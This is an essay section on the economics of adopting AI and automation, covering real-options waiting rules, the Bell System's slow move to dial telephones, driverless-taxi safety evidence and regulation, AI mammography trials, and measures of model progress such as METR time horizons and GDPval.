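Waiting can be better than switching this year, even when a new system's advantage is large enough to justify switching. Suppose a system costs $100,000, lasts indefinitely and saves the same amount every year. At 10 per cent interest, it is worth buying if it saves more than $10,000 a year.

Now suppose its price will halve within a year. A firm that waits earns $10,000 in interest on its money and then buys the system for $50,000. It ends the year with $60,000 left over, minus whatever the system would have saved in the meantime. Buying now is therefore better only if the system saves more than $60,000 in its first year. In general, the firm should buy now if

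S > (r + g)P

where S is the yearly saving, P is today's price, r is the interest rate and g is the share of the price that will disappear over the coming year. With r at 10 per cent and g at 50 per cent, the system has to save 60 per cent of its price each year, instead of 10 per cent.

Waiting another year eventually stops being worthwhile, because the price falls by less each year while the saving stays the same. The price falls by $50,000 in the first year, $25,000 in the second and $12,500 in the third. The table shows how long a firm should wait.

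| Yearly saving | Wait if the price halves every year | Wait if the price falls 5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | 1 year | None |
| $20,000 | 2 years | None |
| $10,000 | 3 years | 8 years |

When progress is fast, firms that would save a lot by switching wait at first, but once they buy, firms that would save less soon follow. When progress is slow, firms that would save a lot buy immediately, and the others follow much later.

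*On technological expectations* (1983) argues that a firm's refusal to adopt a new machine can look irrational to someone who assumes the technology will stay as it is, but make sense once we know how the firm expects it to change. Economists often credit this point to the historian Nathan Rosenberg, who made it in 1976. Weiss (1994) found empirical support for it in *The Effects of Expectations on Technology Adoption*.

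For AI, the rule applies only to up-front costs. A firm that pays for a model by the token gets every later price cut no matter when it started, so falling token prices are no reason to wait. The relevant g is the yearly fall in the cost of connecting the model to the firm's systems and rearranging the work. The rule also leaves out what a firm learns by starting early, which may be worth more than the money it saves by waiting.

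### Waiting to find out more

Even if prices are not falling, a firm may want to wait because it doesn't know how much the new method will be worth. Pindyck gives the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever at no further cost. Widgets sell for $100 this year. Next year the price will move to either $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there.

At 10 per cent interest, the factory's output is worth $1,100 on average, so building it now for $800 brings an expected gain of $300. If the firm waits a year and builds only if the price has risen, the expected gain is $386. By waiting, the firm loses a year of sales but avoids owning a factory that isn't worth its cost. Building now is better only if the factory costs less than $642, so the expected benefit must be at least 1.7 times the cost.

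McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, worked out a general version for projects whose value changes randomly over time. The firm should invest once the benefit reaches β/(β − 1) times the cost, where β is the positive solution of

½σ²β(β − 1) + αβ = ρ

Here σ is the standard deviation of yearly percentage changes in the project's value, α is the value's expected growth rate and ρ is the discount rate. If ρ is 10 per cent and no growth is expected, the benefit must be 1.25 times the cost when σ is 10 per cent, 1.56 times at 20 per cent and 2.38 times at 40 per cent. McDonald and Siegel concluded that it can make sense to wait until the benefit is twice the cost.

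Pindyck points out that this value of waiting disappears if the firm can undo the investment, or if a competitor will take the market in the meantime. Adopting AI software is often easier to undo than building a factory. The billing firm could let three representatives try a rented model for a month and cancel if it went badly, and it would probably learn more than it would by waiting a year. Dismissing the representatives and rebuilding the desk would be much harder to undo, so firms will probably demand a larger advantage before doing it.

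Few firms calculate any of this. But McDonald (1997), in *Real Options and Rules of Thumb in Capital Budgeting*, found that crude rules, such as requiring a minimum rate of return, often come close to the best policy. A finance department that wants new software to pay for itself within two years may be making a reasonable allowance for things it can't predict.

### Nine or ten times better

None of these calculations comes close to the startup founders' rule that a new product must be ten times better. At a 10 per cent discount rate, uncertainty alone would justify requiring benefits of ten times the cost only if σ were about 127 per cent.

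Gourville (2006) reaches a similar number, nine, in *Eager Sellers and Stony Buyers*. He starts from experiments on loss aversion, the tendency to care more about losing something than about gaining it. In one experiment, people who had just received a coffee mug wanted $7.12 on average to give it up, while people choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. Gourville concludes from studies like this that consumers overvalue what they already have by a factor of about three. He argues that developers overvalue their own invention by the same factor, and multiplying the two gives nine.

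The factor of nine is the gap between what developers expect buyers to want and what buyers actually want. By Gourville's numbers, a buyer needs the gains to be about three times the losses, so a product doesn't have to be nine times better before anyone buys it.

Even a factor of three is probably too high. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, combined 607 estimates and found an average factor of 1.955. Squaring that would give 3.8 instead of nine. Gourville also has weaker evidence for his second factor, the developers' bias, than for his first. He infers it from experiments on other people and cites no direct measurement.

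The factor applies only to what the buyer gives up. Suppose AI would save the billing firm 20 cents a complaint, but the manager thinks the loss of human contact is worth 5 cents. If the manager counts that loss three times over, it comes to 15 cents, which is still less than the 20-cent saving. If the firm instead took "ten times better" as a target for cost, it would wait for a system that settles complaints for 36 cents each.

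The tenfold rule has even less support. Gourville attributes it to Andy Grove of Intel, who said that an innovation needs to be ten times better to transform an industry rapidly. The investor Peter Thiel later said that a company seeking a monopoly should have technology ten times better than the closest substitute in some important respect. Both statements are advice to sellers, not estimates of when a buyer gains by switching. Gourville's examples of tenfold improvements include psychiatric drugs over lobotomies, a difference that seems hard to measure.

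The psychology may still matter inside firms. A manager who replaces a working system and fails will probably get more blame than one who passes up a modest saving, which has much the same effect as loss aversion. But the experiments on loss aversion used things like mugs and chocolate bars, so we can't infer from them how strong this effect is in a company with a budget and competitors.

Gourville's more useful point is that the amount of change a product requires can matter more than how good it is. By the end of 2005, Americans had bought more than 80 million DVD players but only 4 million TiVo recorders, although he judges that TiVo was a bigger improvement on the videocassette recorder. Unlike the DVD player, TiVo didn't fit people's habits. By the same logic, a modest AI feature inside software that staff already use could spread faster than a much better system that changes how they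 work. This resistance may not last, however. Gourville's other examples of products that consumers were reluctant to adopt included electric cars, e-books and online groceries, all of which have since become common.

### When the existing method improves too

A firm's existing method can improve while the firm is deciding whether to replace it. Historians call one version of this the sailing-ship effect, after the claim that builders improved sailing ships faster once steamships began competing with them. Historians disagree about how much of that improvement was a response to steam.

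Advances in AI often improve the existing method as well as the system that would replace it. Suppose a chatbot that drafts replies lets each representative settle nine complaints an hour instead of six. The wage cost of a complaint falls from $3.59 to $2.39. The AI system that handles complaints for $3.39 each was 20 cents cheaper than a representative, but it is now a dollar more expensive than a representative with a chatbot. Better AI can therefore delay full automation until the system that works without a representative improves enough to make up the difference.

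Sellers of old technology can also cut their prices. A company that has already recovered the cost of developing its phone-menu software can profitably sell it for little more than the cost of supporting it. A new rival still has to recover its development costs, so its product may have to be much better to win the same customer.

### The telephone exchange

The most thoroughly studied case of slow automation is probably the American telephone exchange. Early callers told an operator whom they wanted, and the operator connected the two lines by plugging a wire into a switchboard. In 1889, Almon Strowger invented a machine to do this, but AT&T, whose Bell System served most of the country for most of the next century, didn't replace its last manual exchange until 1978.

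*Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) examines why AT&T took so long to replace telephone operators with machines. For the first thirty years, part of the reason was that the machines weren't good enough. AT&T tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s and found that it neither saved much money nor improved service. Operators were already fast and accurate, and better switchboards kept helping them. The machines didn't match them on connection times and error rates until around 1917.

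The other obstacle was that almost everything else in the business relied on the operator. The operator who answered a call also timed it and wrote the billing ticket, and helped callers who had the wrong number. To remove that person from local calls, AT&T had to redesign the work around the call as well:

- Every customer needed a telephone with a dial, a new number and a new directory.
- Exchanges needed new wiring and sometimes new buildings, plus equipment that could pass calls between automatic and manual exchanges.
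- AT&T had to teach the public to dial, which it did through newspapers, radio, film previews and demonstrations.
- Regulators had to approve any change in prices.

In a city with several exchanges, callers would ask for an exchange by name and then give a four-digit number, but a dial had only the ten digits. This was one of the hardest problems, and AT&T solved it by printing letters next to the digits, so that callers could dial the first three characters of the exchange's name.

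Feigenbaum and Gross use a small model to show why AT&T couldn't automate only the switching and leave the rest. Suppose each unit of some activity, such as billing, costs $1 before any savings. Automating the switching saves 10 cents, and so does automating the billing. Using the same technology for both, whether manual or automatic, saves another 15 cents because they fit together. The cost is then 85 cents if both are manual, 90 cents if only the switching is automatic, and 65 cents if both are automatic. Automating only the switching raises the cost by 5 cents, even though the machine is cheaper at switching. Automating both saves 20 cents, but the firm also has to pay for changing everything at once.

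### Why large cities came first

In 1917 AT&T began advising its local companies to adopt automatic switching in large cities. Its engineers expected to need 70 to 80 per cent fewer operators. The first Bell dial telephones went into service in Norfolk, Virginia, in 1919, and dial service reached 32 per cent of the system by 1930 and 60 per cent by 1940.

How early a city switched depended mainly on its size. By 1940, 98 per cent of the 50 largest cities in the sample had at least some dial service, compared with 79 per cent of the next 50, 31 per cent of those ranked 101 to 500, and 7 per cent of the rest. Large exchanges could spread the fixed cost over more calls, but Feigenbaum and Gross think it mattered more that manual switching became more expensive per customer as a city grew. This happened because the number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of subscribers,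 and a city with 45,000 subscribers has more than a billion. A machine that lowered the cost of each connection therefore saved far more in a large city than in a small town.

Operators' work probably grew more slowly than the square of the number of telephones, because operators handle only the calls people make, not every possible call. Between 1902 and 1937, the number of telephones in the country grew about tenfold, but the number of calls grew only about sixfold. Still, calls in a large city often had to pass through two or three operators, so the general point holds.

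Outside the Bell System, small towns had automated first. Price (2019) recounts in *Goodbye, Operator* that the independent companies that competed with Bell opened the first automatic exchange in La Porte, Indiana, in 1892, and installed most of the early ones in small towns and rural areas. Feigenbaum and Gross explain that these places had trouble staffing a switchboard around the clock. A town with a single exchange also had no exchange names to dial. An automatic exchange was worth installing there decades before it was worth installing in Chicago, because it had to work with much less that was already in place.

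Price disagrees somewhat with Feigenbaum and Gross about what finally led Bell to switch. Price thinks rising wages during and after the First World War were probably the main trigger. Feigenbaum and Gross find that cities where more young women had jobs, which should have made operators harder to hire, did not switch any earlier. Both could be right, since a national rise in wages could have persuaded headquarters to start, while the size of each city determined when its turn came. AT&T's growth was also a problem, since by 1930 people in the industry worried that the company would soon need to employ most of the eligible young women in American cities.

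Bell's monopoly may explain some of the delay. Feigenbaum and Gross doubt it, partly because regulation rewarded AT&T for investing in equipment and because Britain took from 1912 to 1976 to automate its exchanges and Australia from 1912 to 1991. But the British and Australian telephone services were state-run, so the comparison doesn't show what competition would have done. The independent companies, which did face competition, automated first.

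Automation was slow nationally but abrupt in each city. A city of up to 100,000 people usually switched to dial overnight, and its number of operators fell by nearly half. The industry meanwhile hired more clerks, mechanics and electrical engineers. Because demand for telephone service grew so fast, the total number of operators still rose from about 178,000 in 1920 to about 342,000 in the middle of the century, according to Price.

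### AI agents as drop-in workers

In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that AI would become easier for firms to adopt. He accepted that getting value from a chatbot takes a lot of tedious work, but he expected that by about 2027 a firm could bring in AI as it would a new remote employee. This "drop-in remote worker" would read the company's documents, use its existing software and exchange messages with colleagues. He thought it might arrive before firms had finished integrating earlier models, in which case the use of AI would jump instead of rising smoothly.

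In the telephone example, a drop-in worker would be a machine that sits at the old switchboard, listens to the caller and writes the billing ticket by hand. Nobody would need a new telephone or a new number. Using the numbers above, the firm would save 10 cents on switching and keep the 15 cents it gets from a system whose parts fit together. The cost would fall from 85 to 75 cents without any other change, so automating a single task would be profitable.

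An AI agent that can read an email and fill in a form can work with procedures that a firm designed for people, which Strowger's telephone switch could not. This seems to me the best argument against using the Bell System as a guide to AI. The firm still has to do some work to fit the agent in, such as setting spending limits and teaching it the firm's unwritten exceptions. But once an agent has learned these exceptions, the firm can copy the agent, whereas it has to train each new person separately.

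The evidence since 2024 is mixed. Agents' share of the tokens on OpenRouter more than quadrupled in less than a year, which looks like a jump. But many OpenRouter users write software, and agents fit easily into work that already consists of text files and automated tests. At the average price that businesses on Ramp pay per token, the median firm's AI spending would buy only about three long agent conversations per employee per month. Most firms are clearly not using AI as drop-in workers yet, although the top 1 per cent spend enough to be doing so.

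The prospect of drop-in workers could be holding some firms back. Suppose connecting an AI system to the billing records costs $50,000 today, and the firm expects an agent to do the same job for $5,000 next year. By the waiting rule, with g at 90 per cent and r at 10 per cent, connecting it now makes sense only if the system will save at least $50,000 in the coming year. At 20 cents a complaint, saving that much takes a desk of twenty representatives. If the firm expected the cost to stay at $50,000, a desk of two would be enough. Firms that believe Aschenbrenner should therefore spend less on integration now, which will make the jump larger if he is right.

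## Where equal performance is not enough: driving and medicine

The billing firm can decide for itself when AI is good enough, because a botched refund mostly costs the firm money. Mistakes in driving a taxi or looking for cancer can injure or kill other people, so regulators, courts and the public also have a say, and they often want AI to do better than the person it replaces.

### Liability, blame and identical copies

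A taxi company that counted only its own costs might accept driverless cars that crashed more often than its human drivers. Suppose human-driven taxis have 4 injury crashes per million miles, each crash costs the company $100,000, and wages are $1 a mile. Wages and crashes then cost $1.4 million per million miles. If the driverless cars' other running costs were no higher, the company would save money as long as they had fewer than 14 injury crashes per million miles, or 3.5 times the human rate.

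Liability can reverse this. People mostly blame the driver for an ordinary crash, but they blame a company for a driverless one, and the company has more money and many more cars on the road. If each driverless crash cost the company $1 million in damages and lost business, the break-even point would fall to 1.4 crashes per million miles, so the cars would have to be almost three times as safe as human drivers.

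A company can also lose its permission to operate after a single crash. In October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because regulators said the company had misrepresented safety information, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi service the following year.

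Identical software adds the risk that every car will make the same mistake at once. Suppose 1,000 drivers each have a one in 1,000 chance of misreading a new road sign. On average one of them will misread it, and ten are very unlikely to. If 1,000 cars run the same software, there is a one in 1,000 chance that all of them will misread the sign, and otherwise none will. The average is the same, but a regulator who fears the worst case will want a lower average from the software. Waymo, a driverless taxi company, had recalled 3,900 cars by June 2026, as Hawkins notes in *After 3,900 Waymo Recalls, The US Suggests Removing Brake Requirements For Robotaxis* (2026). That is close to its whole fleet. However, a company can correct a software fault in every car at once, which nobody can do with a bad habit among human drivers.

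### How many miles it takes to prove a small advantage

Even a regulator who would accept any improvement over human drivers needs evidence of that improvement. Fatal crashes are so rare that collecting this evidence takes an enormous amount of driving. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*, a release from the federal road safety agency, puts the US rate at 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles.

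Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the research institute RAND, worked out how far driverless cars would have to travel. Their formula can be written as

n = (6.2/λ) × (1 − A)/A²

where n is the number of miles, λ is the human death rate per mile, and A is the share of deaths that the cars really prevent. The 6.2 reflects two choices. The test should have only a 5 per cent chance of declaring the cars safer when they are not, and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the advantage if it exists. The table applies the formula to the 2025 death rate. Its last column uses the pace of 4 million miles a week that Waymo reported after about 170 million miles of driverless travel.

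| True reduction in deaths | Miles needed | Time at 4 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 214 billion | 1,000 years |
| 10% | 51 billion | 240 years |
| 20% | 11 billion | 54 years |
| 50% | 1.1 billion | 5 years |

Halving the advantage roughly quadruples the distance, because A is squared. The formula is approximate and gives too short a distance when the expected number of deaths is small, as in the last row. A regulator who insisted on proof of fewer deaths before allowing wide use would in effect demand a large advantage, even if a small one were acceptable in principle.

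Injuries are common enough that an improvement could be detected much sooner. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, detecting a 20 per cent improvement would take about 33 million miles, or two months of driving. But a lower injury rate is evidence of a lower death rate only if the two fall together. Small improvements between software versions are even harder to confirm. Waymo pools its results across versions because dividing the miles among them would make each comparison less precise.

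### How much safer people want the cars to be

In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) surveyed 499 people. They showed different people different levels of traffic risk and recorded what share accepted each level, for self-driving cars and for ordinary ones. For the same share of people to accept both, self-driving cars had to be about four to five times as safe, or 75 to 80 per cent less risky, according to Claims Journal (2018).

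People may demand this partly because they compare the car with themselves. In the survey behind *Safer than the average human*, most drivers rated themselves better than average. Most also wanted a self-driving car to be safer than they thought they were before they would ride in one, buy one or allow it on public roads. To these people, a car slightly safer than the average driver would seem less safe than driving themselves.

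I wouldn't treat the factor of four or five as a precise requirement. Few people have a feel for the difference between one death per 100 million miles and one per 400 million, and answering a question about risk is different from deciding whether to get into a taxi.

### The case for starting with a small advantage

RAND published the best-known argument against waiting for a large margin. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves modeled 500 possible futures that differed in how fast the cars improve, how fast people adopt them and how much people drive. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of them:

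- Cars that are 10 per cent safer than the average driver go on sale in 2020. They become about 90 per cent safer by 2035 and account for 80 per cent of all miles after 40 years. By 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives.
- Regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. People adopt them faster, reaching 80 per cent of miles in 30 years, but by 2070 they have saved only 580,000 lives.

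Kalra and Groves also compared a 10 per cent threshold with thresholds of 75 and 90 per cent. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reports that the 10 per cent threshold saved more lives over 15 years in nearly all conditions, and over 30 years in every condition they explored.

Very little of this gain comes from the cars' initial 10 per cent safety advantage. If cars that were 10 per cent safer drove 5 per cent of all miles, they would prevent about 185 of 37,000 deaths a year. Cars that were 90 per cent safer and drove 80 per cent of all miles would prevent more than 26,000. In the model, starting early saves lives mainly because much safer cars come into wide use sooner, since the cars improve with driving experience and buyers take decades to replace their old ones.

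The argument therefore depends on whether cars have to be in wide use before they become very safe, and Waymo's record suggests that they don't. Its cars drive 4 million miles a week, about one in every 16,000 miles Americans drive, and they are already much safer than the average driver in the cities where they operate. A company that can learn this much from a small fleet has less need to sell mediocre cars to millions of people. The time people take to adopt the cars is a stronger reason to start early, because it applies however the cars learn.

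Public reaction is the other weakness. Kalra acknowledged that a backlash after one crash could halt the industry and cost more lives in the end, and thought the right threshold was probably somewhere between slightly better and nearly perfect. (Her husband was president of a self-driving vehicle company at the time, which RAND disclosed, adding that he had no influence on the study.)

### What driverless taxis have achieved

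By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. At the human crash rate for the same areas, they would have been in about 58 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, but they were in 3, or 95 per cent fewer. They were also in 82 per cent fewer crashes that caused any injury, and 93 per cent fewer that injured pedestrians. The smallest reduction in injury crashes, 48 per cent, was for rear-end collisions.

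The company made these comparisons itself, but it used crash reports that it must file with the government, and it publishes the data. An earlier version covering 56.7 million miles, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. The comparison leaves out freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow. The human benchmark also includes drunk drivers and old cars, which makes it easier to beat, although the age of the cars seems to matter little. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than all human-driven cars and 90 per cent fewer than recent models. Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough to draw conclusions about deaths alone.

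An 82 per cent reduction makes the cars 5.6 times as safe as human drivers on injuries, slightly more than the public asked for in the survey by Liu and colleagues. Yet they do a tiny share of the country's driving. Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). Safety evidently isn't the only limit on expansion. Each car costs money, and Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their miles in California without a passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*), so each paid mile has to cover the cost of almost two.

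Rules also limit expansion. US safety standards are written for cars with human drivers, so a company that builds one without the usual controls needs an exemption or a change in the standards. Popa's *Trump DOT proposes dropping brake pedal requirement for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Department of Transportation proposed dropping the requirement for vehicles built only to drive themselves. The following month, Amazon's Zoox received the first commercial exemption for a driverless car, according to Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026).

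Those two steps concern equipment, not how well the car drives. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) describes federal work on requirements for how the cars behave on the road, which was still under way in July. States also have their own rules, so a company that has satisfied one state may have to qualify again in the next, however safe its cars are. DDOT's *State of U.S. Automated Vehicle Policy* (2026), a review for the District of Columbia's transport department, calls for a framework that combines federal and state regulation.

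### When "no worse" is the test

Medical researchers often use non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new method is worse than the existing one by more than a margin they fix in advance. The new method doesn't have to be better, which makes sense when it has some other advantage, such as needing less labor.

The largest example for AI in breast screening is the Swedish MASAI trial. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report its final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or AI-supported screening, in which AI scored each mammogram for cancer risk from 1 to 10. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*,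 one radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also supported the radiologists in detecting cancers.

The main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. The AI group had 1.55 per 1,000 women and the standard group 1.76, a ratio of 0.88 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end of the interval was below 1.20, the limit the researchers had set for judging AI no worse than standard screening. Screening with AI found a larger share of the cancers, 80.5 per cent against 73.8, with no more false alarms.

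AusDoc's headline, that AI cuts interval cancers by 12 per cent, overstates the result, which is compatible with anything from a 35 per cent reduction to an 18 per cent increase. A trial would need about 590,000 women in each group, eleven times as many as MASAI had, to have an 80 per cent chance of confirming a true reduction of 12 per cent. The non-inferiority test needed far fewer women because it only had to rule out AI being worse by more than a set margin.

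The same approach would help with cars, and Kalra and Paddock mention it as an option if people agreed to accept cars that might be slightly worse than human drivers. If the cars really prevented 20 per cent of deaths, it would take about 2.8 billion miles to show that they are no more than 20 per cent worse than people, a quarter of the distance needed to show that they are better. But it is hard to imagine a regulator publicly accepting that driverless cars might kill up to 20 per cent more people than human drivers do.

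Screening can use the easier test partly because a radiologist still looks at every mammogram and remains responsible for the result. AI replaces most of the second readings, which reduced the total number of readings by about 44 per cent in earlier results from MASAI. Removing the last reader would be a much bigger step, because nobody would catch what the AI missed and a hospital would have to defend the AI's decisions without a doctor who had seen the images.

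Denmark's capital region introduced a similar system in late 2021, and Andreas Lauritzen and colleagues reported in 2024 that it had cut the reading workload by about a third. The need for radiologists falls by less than that, because they also examine the women whom screening calls back and read other kinds of scans. Where radiologists are scarce, queues will probably get shorter and few jobs will be lost.

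### Seeing an algorithm make a mistake

People may demand a large margin partly because of how they react to a machine's errors. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to bet on forecasts from either a statistical model or a person. One task was to forecast how well business students would do. People who had seen the model make forecasts were less willing to bet on it than people who had not, even when they had seen it do better than the human. They seemed to lose confidence in the model faster than in a person who made larger mistakes.

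Later experiments found the opposite. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore gave people advice on tasks such as guessing someone's weight from a photograph. People moved their answers further toward the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. These results don't necessarily conflict with the earlier ones, because most people in the later experiments hadn't seen the algorithm fail. The radiologists who followed wrong suggestions from a simulated AI product also had no way of knowing at the time which ones were wrong.

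If that is right, the margin people demand depends on how visible the errors are. When a driverless taxi hits someone, it is on the news that evening. When AI gives a low score to a mammogram with a tumor, the mistake may not be discovered until two years later, if ever, and a radiologist will have missed the tumor too. This difference could help explain why the required margin is larger in driving than in screening, though none of these experiments tested that explanation.

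### Whether the demanded margin shrinks with use

Many people have become comfortable with self-driving cars. When Waymo was first preparing a driverless taxi service, 85 per cent of baby boomers and 73 per cent of millennials told the motoring organization AAA that they were afraid to ride in self-driving cars, according to Science News' *When it comes to self-driving cars, what's safe enough?*. In September 2026, Waymo gave 1.53 million driverless rides in California alone, about 51,000 a day, according to state figures that Hubbard cites.

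This doesn't show that they would now accept a smaller margin. Waymo's cars already meet the fivefold standard for injuries, so its passengers have never had to decide whether to ride in a car only 10 per cent safer than a human driver. Its passengers are also the people who were most willing to try a driverless car. To find out whether the margin people demand has changed, someone would have to repeat the survey by Liu and colleagues in a city with driverless taxis and in a similar city without them.

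I expect passengers to require a smaller safety advantage over human drivers as they get used to driverless cars, but regulators may require a larger one. Once very safe driverless cars are common, being slightly safer than a human driver will no longer be enough. A new company entering a city may then have to match a system that has already prevented four out of five injury crashes.

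## What each generation of models adds

In most of the examples so far, the AI's success rate stayed fixed while the firm decided how to respond. In reality, a better model comes out every few months. It might do nearly every task slightly better than the last one, or it might succeed almost every time at one group of tasks that the last one almost always failed, and improve little else. Workers would have years to see gradual gains coming, but a sudden jump could catch a whole occupation unprepared.

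### What workers thought of AI's answers

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) call gradual progress a "rising tide" and sudden progress a "crashing wave". To find out which better describes AI, they collected more than 60,000 ratings of its work from people with experience in the relevant occupation.

The researchers began with the tasks in O\*NET and kept the 62.6 per cent on which, by GPT-4's estimate, a language model might save at least a tenth of the time. GPT-5 then wrote short, self-contained examples of each task. Forty-one models released between June 2023 and August 2025 wrote answers of up to 700 words. Each worker scored five models' answers to the same example from 1 to 9, without knowing that AI had written them. A score of 7 means that a manager would accept the answer without edits, 8 that it is as good as an average worker's, and 9 that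 it is better. The results so far cover 6,648 tasks. The median example would take a person 2.75 hours, by the workers' estimates.

Across all the models, 60 per cent of answers were at least minimally sufficient, 49.7 per cent were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27 per cent were better. Legal work had the lowest rate of sufficient answers (49.8 per cent), and installation, maintenance and repair had the highest (69.0 per cent). These rates count only the parts of those jobs that a language model could attempt. The rate for office and administrative support, which includes the billing firm's representatives, was 63.9 per cent.

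The length of the task made surprisingly little difference. The fitted curve is

ln(p/(1 − p)) = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(T)

where p is the success rate and T is the time in minutes that a person would need. The left side is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of success. On this curve, AI succeeds at 63 per cent of one-hour tasks, 57 per cent of ten-hour tasks and 50 per cent of hundred-hour tasks.

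Newer models outdid older ones by about the same amount on tasks of every length, while larger models outdid smaller ones mainly on short tasks. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the best models succeeded about 60 per cent of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and a little over 70 per cent in the third quarter of 2025. The odds of success rose from 1.5 to about 2.3 in those fifteen months, a pace at which they double roughly every two years.

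If a new model comes out every four months, each one adds about 3 percentage points to a success rate of 60 per cent. For the one-hour task in the section on accuracy, where a person checks every attempt and redoes the failures, 3 points save less than two minutes, so a firm could reasonably ignore a release like that.

### Time horizons

The best-known evidence for more sudden progress comes from METR, a research organization that tests what AI agents can do. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. Its original study used 170 tasks in software, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) reports that the study found the time horizon of the best models was doubling every seven months.

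METR later expanded the set to 228 tasks and kept adding new models until Claude Mythos in May 2026. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) describe the method in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Software engineers typically make about four timed attempts at each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An expert supplied the time for the 29 per cent of tasks that had no usable timing. Each AI model then attempts each task several times on its own, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. METR then fits a separate curve for each model, using the same form as the one above.

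These curves are much steeper than the one from the workers' ratings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, had a 50 per cent horizon of about 55 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of about 20 minutes, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026). A curve through those two points gives a success rate of 96 per cent on tasks of five and a half minutes and 4 per cent on tasks of nine hours. In the workers' ratings, the same hundredfold increase in length would lower the success rate by only about 13 percentage points.

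### Why the slope matters

When a new model can do tasks twice as long as its predecessor could at the same success rate, the improvement on any particular task depends on the slope of the curve, which is how far the log-odds of success fall when a task becomes ten times longer. The table starts from a task on which the old model succeeds 60 per cent of the time. The last column shows how many doublings in task length it takes to raise the success rate on one task from 10 to 90 per cent.

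| Slope | Source of the slope | Success rate after one doubling | Doublings from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | Workers' ratings | 62% | 54 |
| 1.08 | METR's tasks, all models together | 67% | 14 |
| 2.0 | Chosen for illustration | 73% | 7 |
| 3.2 | METR's tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone | 80% | 5 |

A doubling adds about 2 points on the flat curve, which few firms would notice, and 13 points on the illustrative curve. METR's data support slopes both flatter and steeper than the illustrative one. Mertens and colleagues calculated the 1.08 from METR's results for all models at once, and mixing models flattens the curve because a task that an old model fails may be easy for a new one. A single model's curve is a better guide to what the next release will do, and the curve for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is steeper than the illustrative one. In the workers' ratings, however, most single-model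 curves were no steeper than the combined curve.

Doubling times can mislead when success falls more steeply with task length in one dataset than in another. In the workers' ratings, the length of task that AI could do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, which looks far faster than METR's seven months. But on a flat curve, even a tiny gain in success rate corresponds to a large gain in task length. Mertens and colleagues point this out and prefer to track the success rate, which rises faster on METR's tasks. With a seven-month doubling time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's slope, four months of progress would add about 12 points to a success rate of 60 per cent, compared with 3 points in the workers' ratings.

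The slope also varies within METR's own tasks. Nguyen and Fithian refitted the data with a curve that could bend, and it predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's approach did. The curve was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in this range were about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes, so some of the models that followed it probably improved less than their horizons suggest.

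### Whole pieces of work

METR's tasks and the workers' examples differ from the work firms pay for. Two other projects compare AI's finished work with a professional's.

In *GDPval*, an OpenAI study, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to write tasks based on their own work. The full set has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and each would take an expert seven hours on average. For 220 of them, other experts compared unlabeled AI and human work, often spending more than an hour on a comparison. They judged the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the study, as good as or better than the human's in 47.6 per cent of cases. The scores of successive OpenAI models rose roughly linearly.

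Some of the improvement came from prompting rather than new models. A prompt that told GPT-5 to check its work carefully, for instance by looking at images of the finished pages, helped raise its score by 5 percentage points. New releases took about half a year to produce a gain of that size in the workers' ratings.

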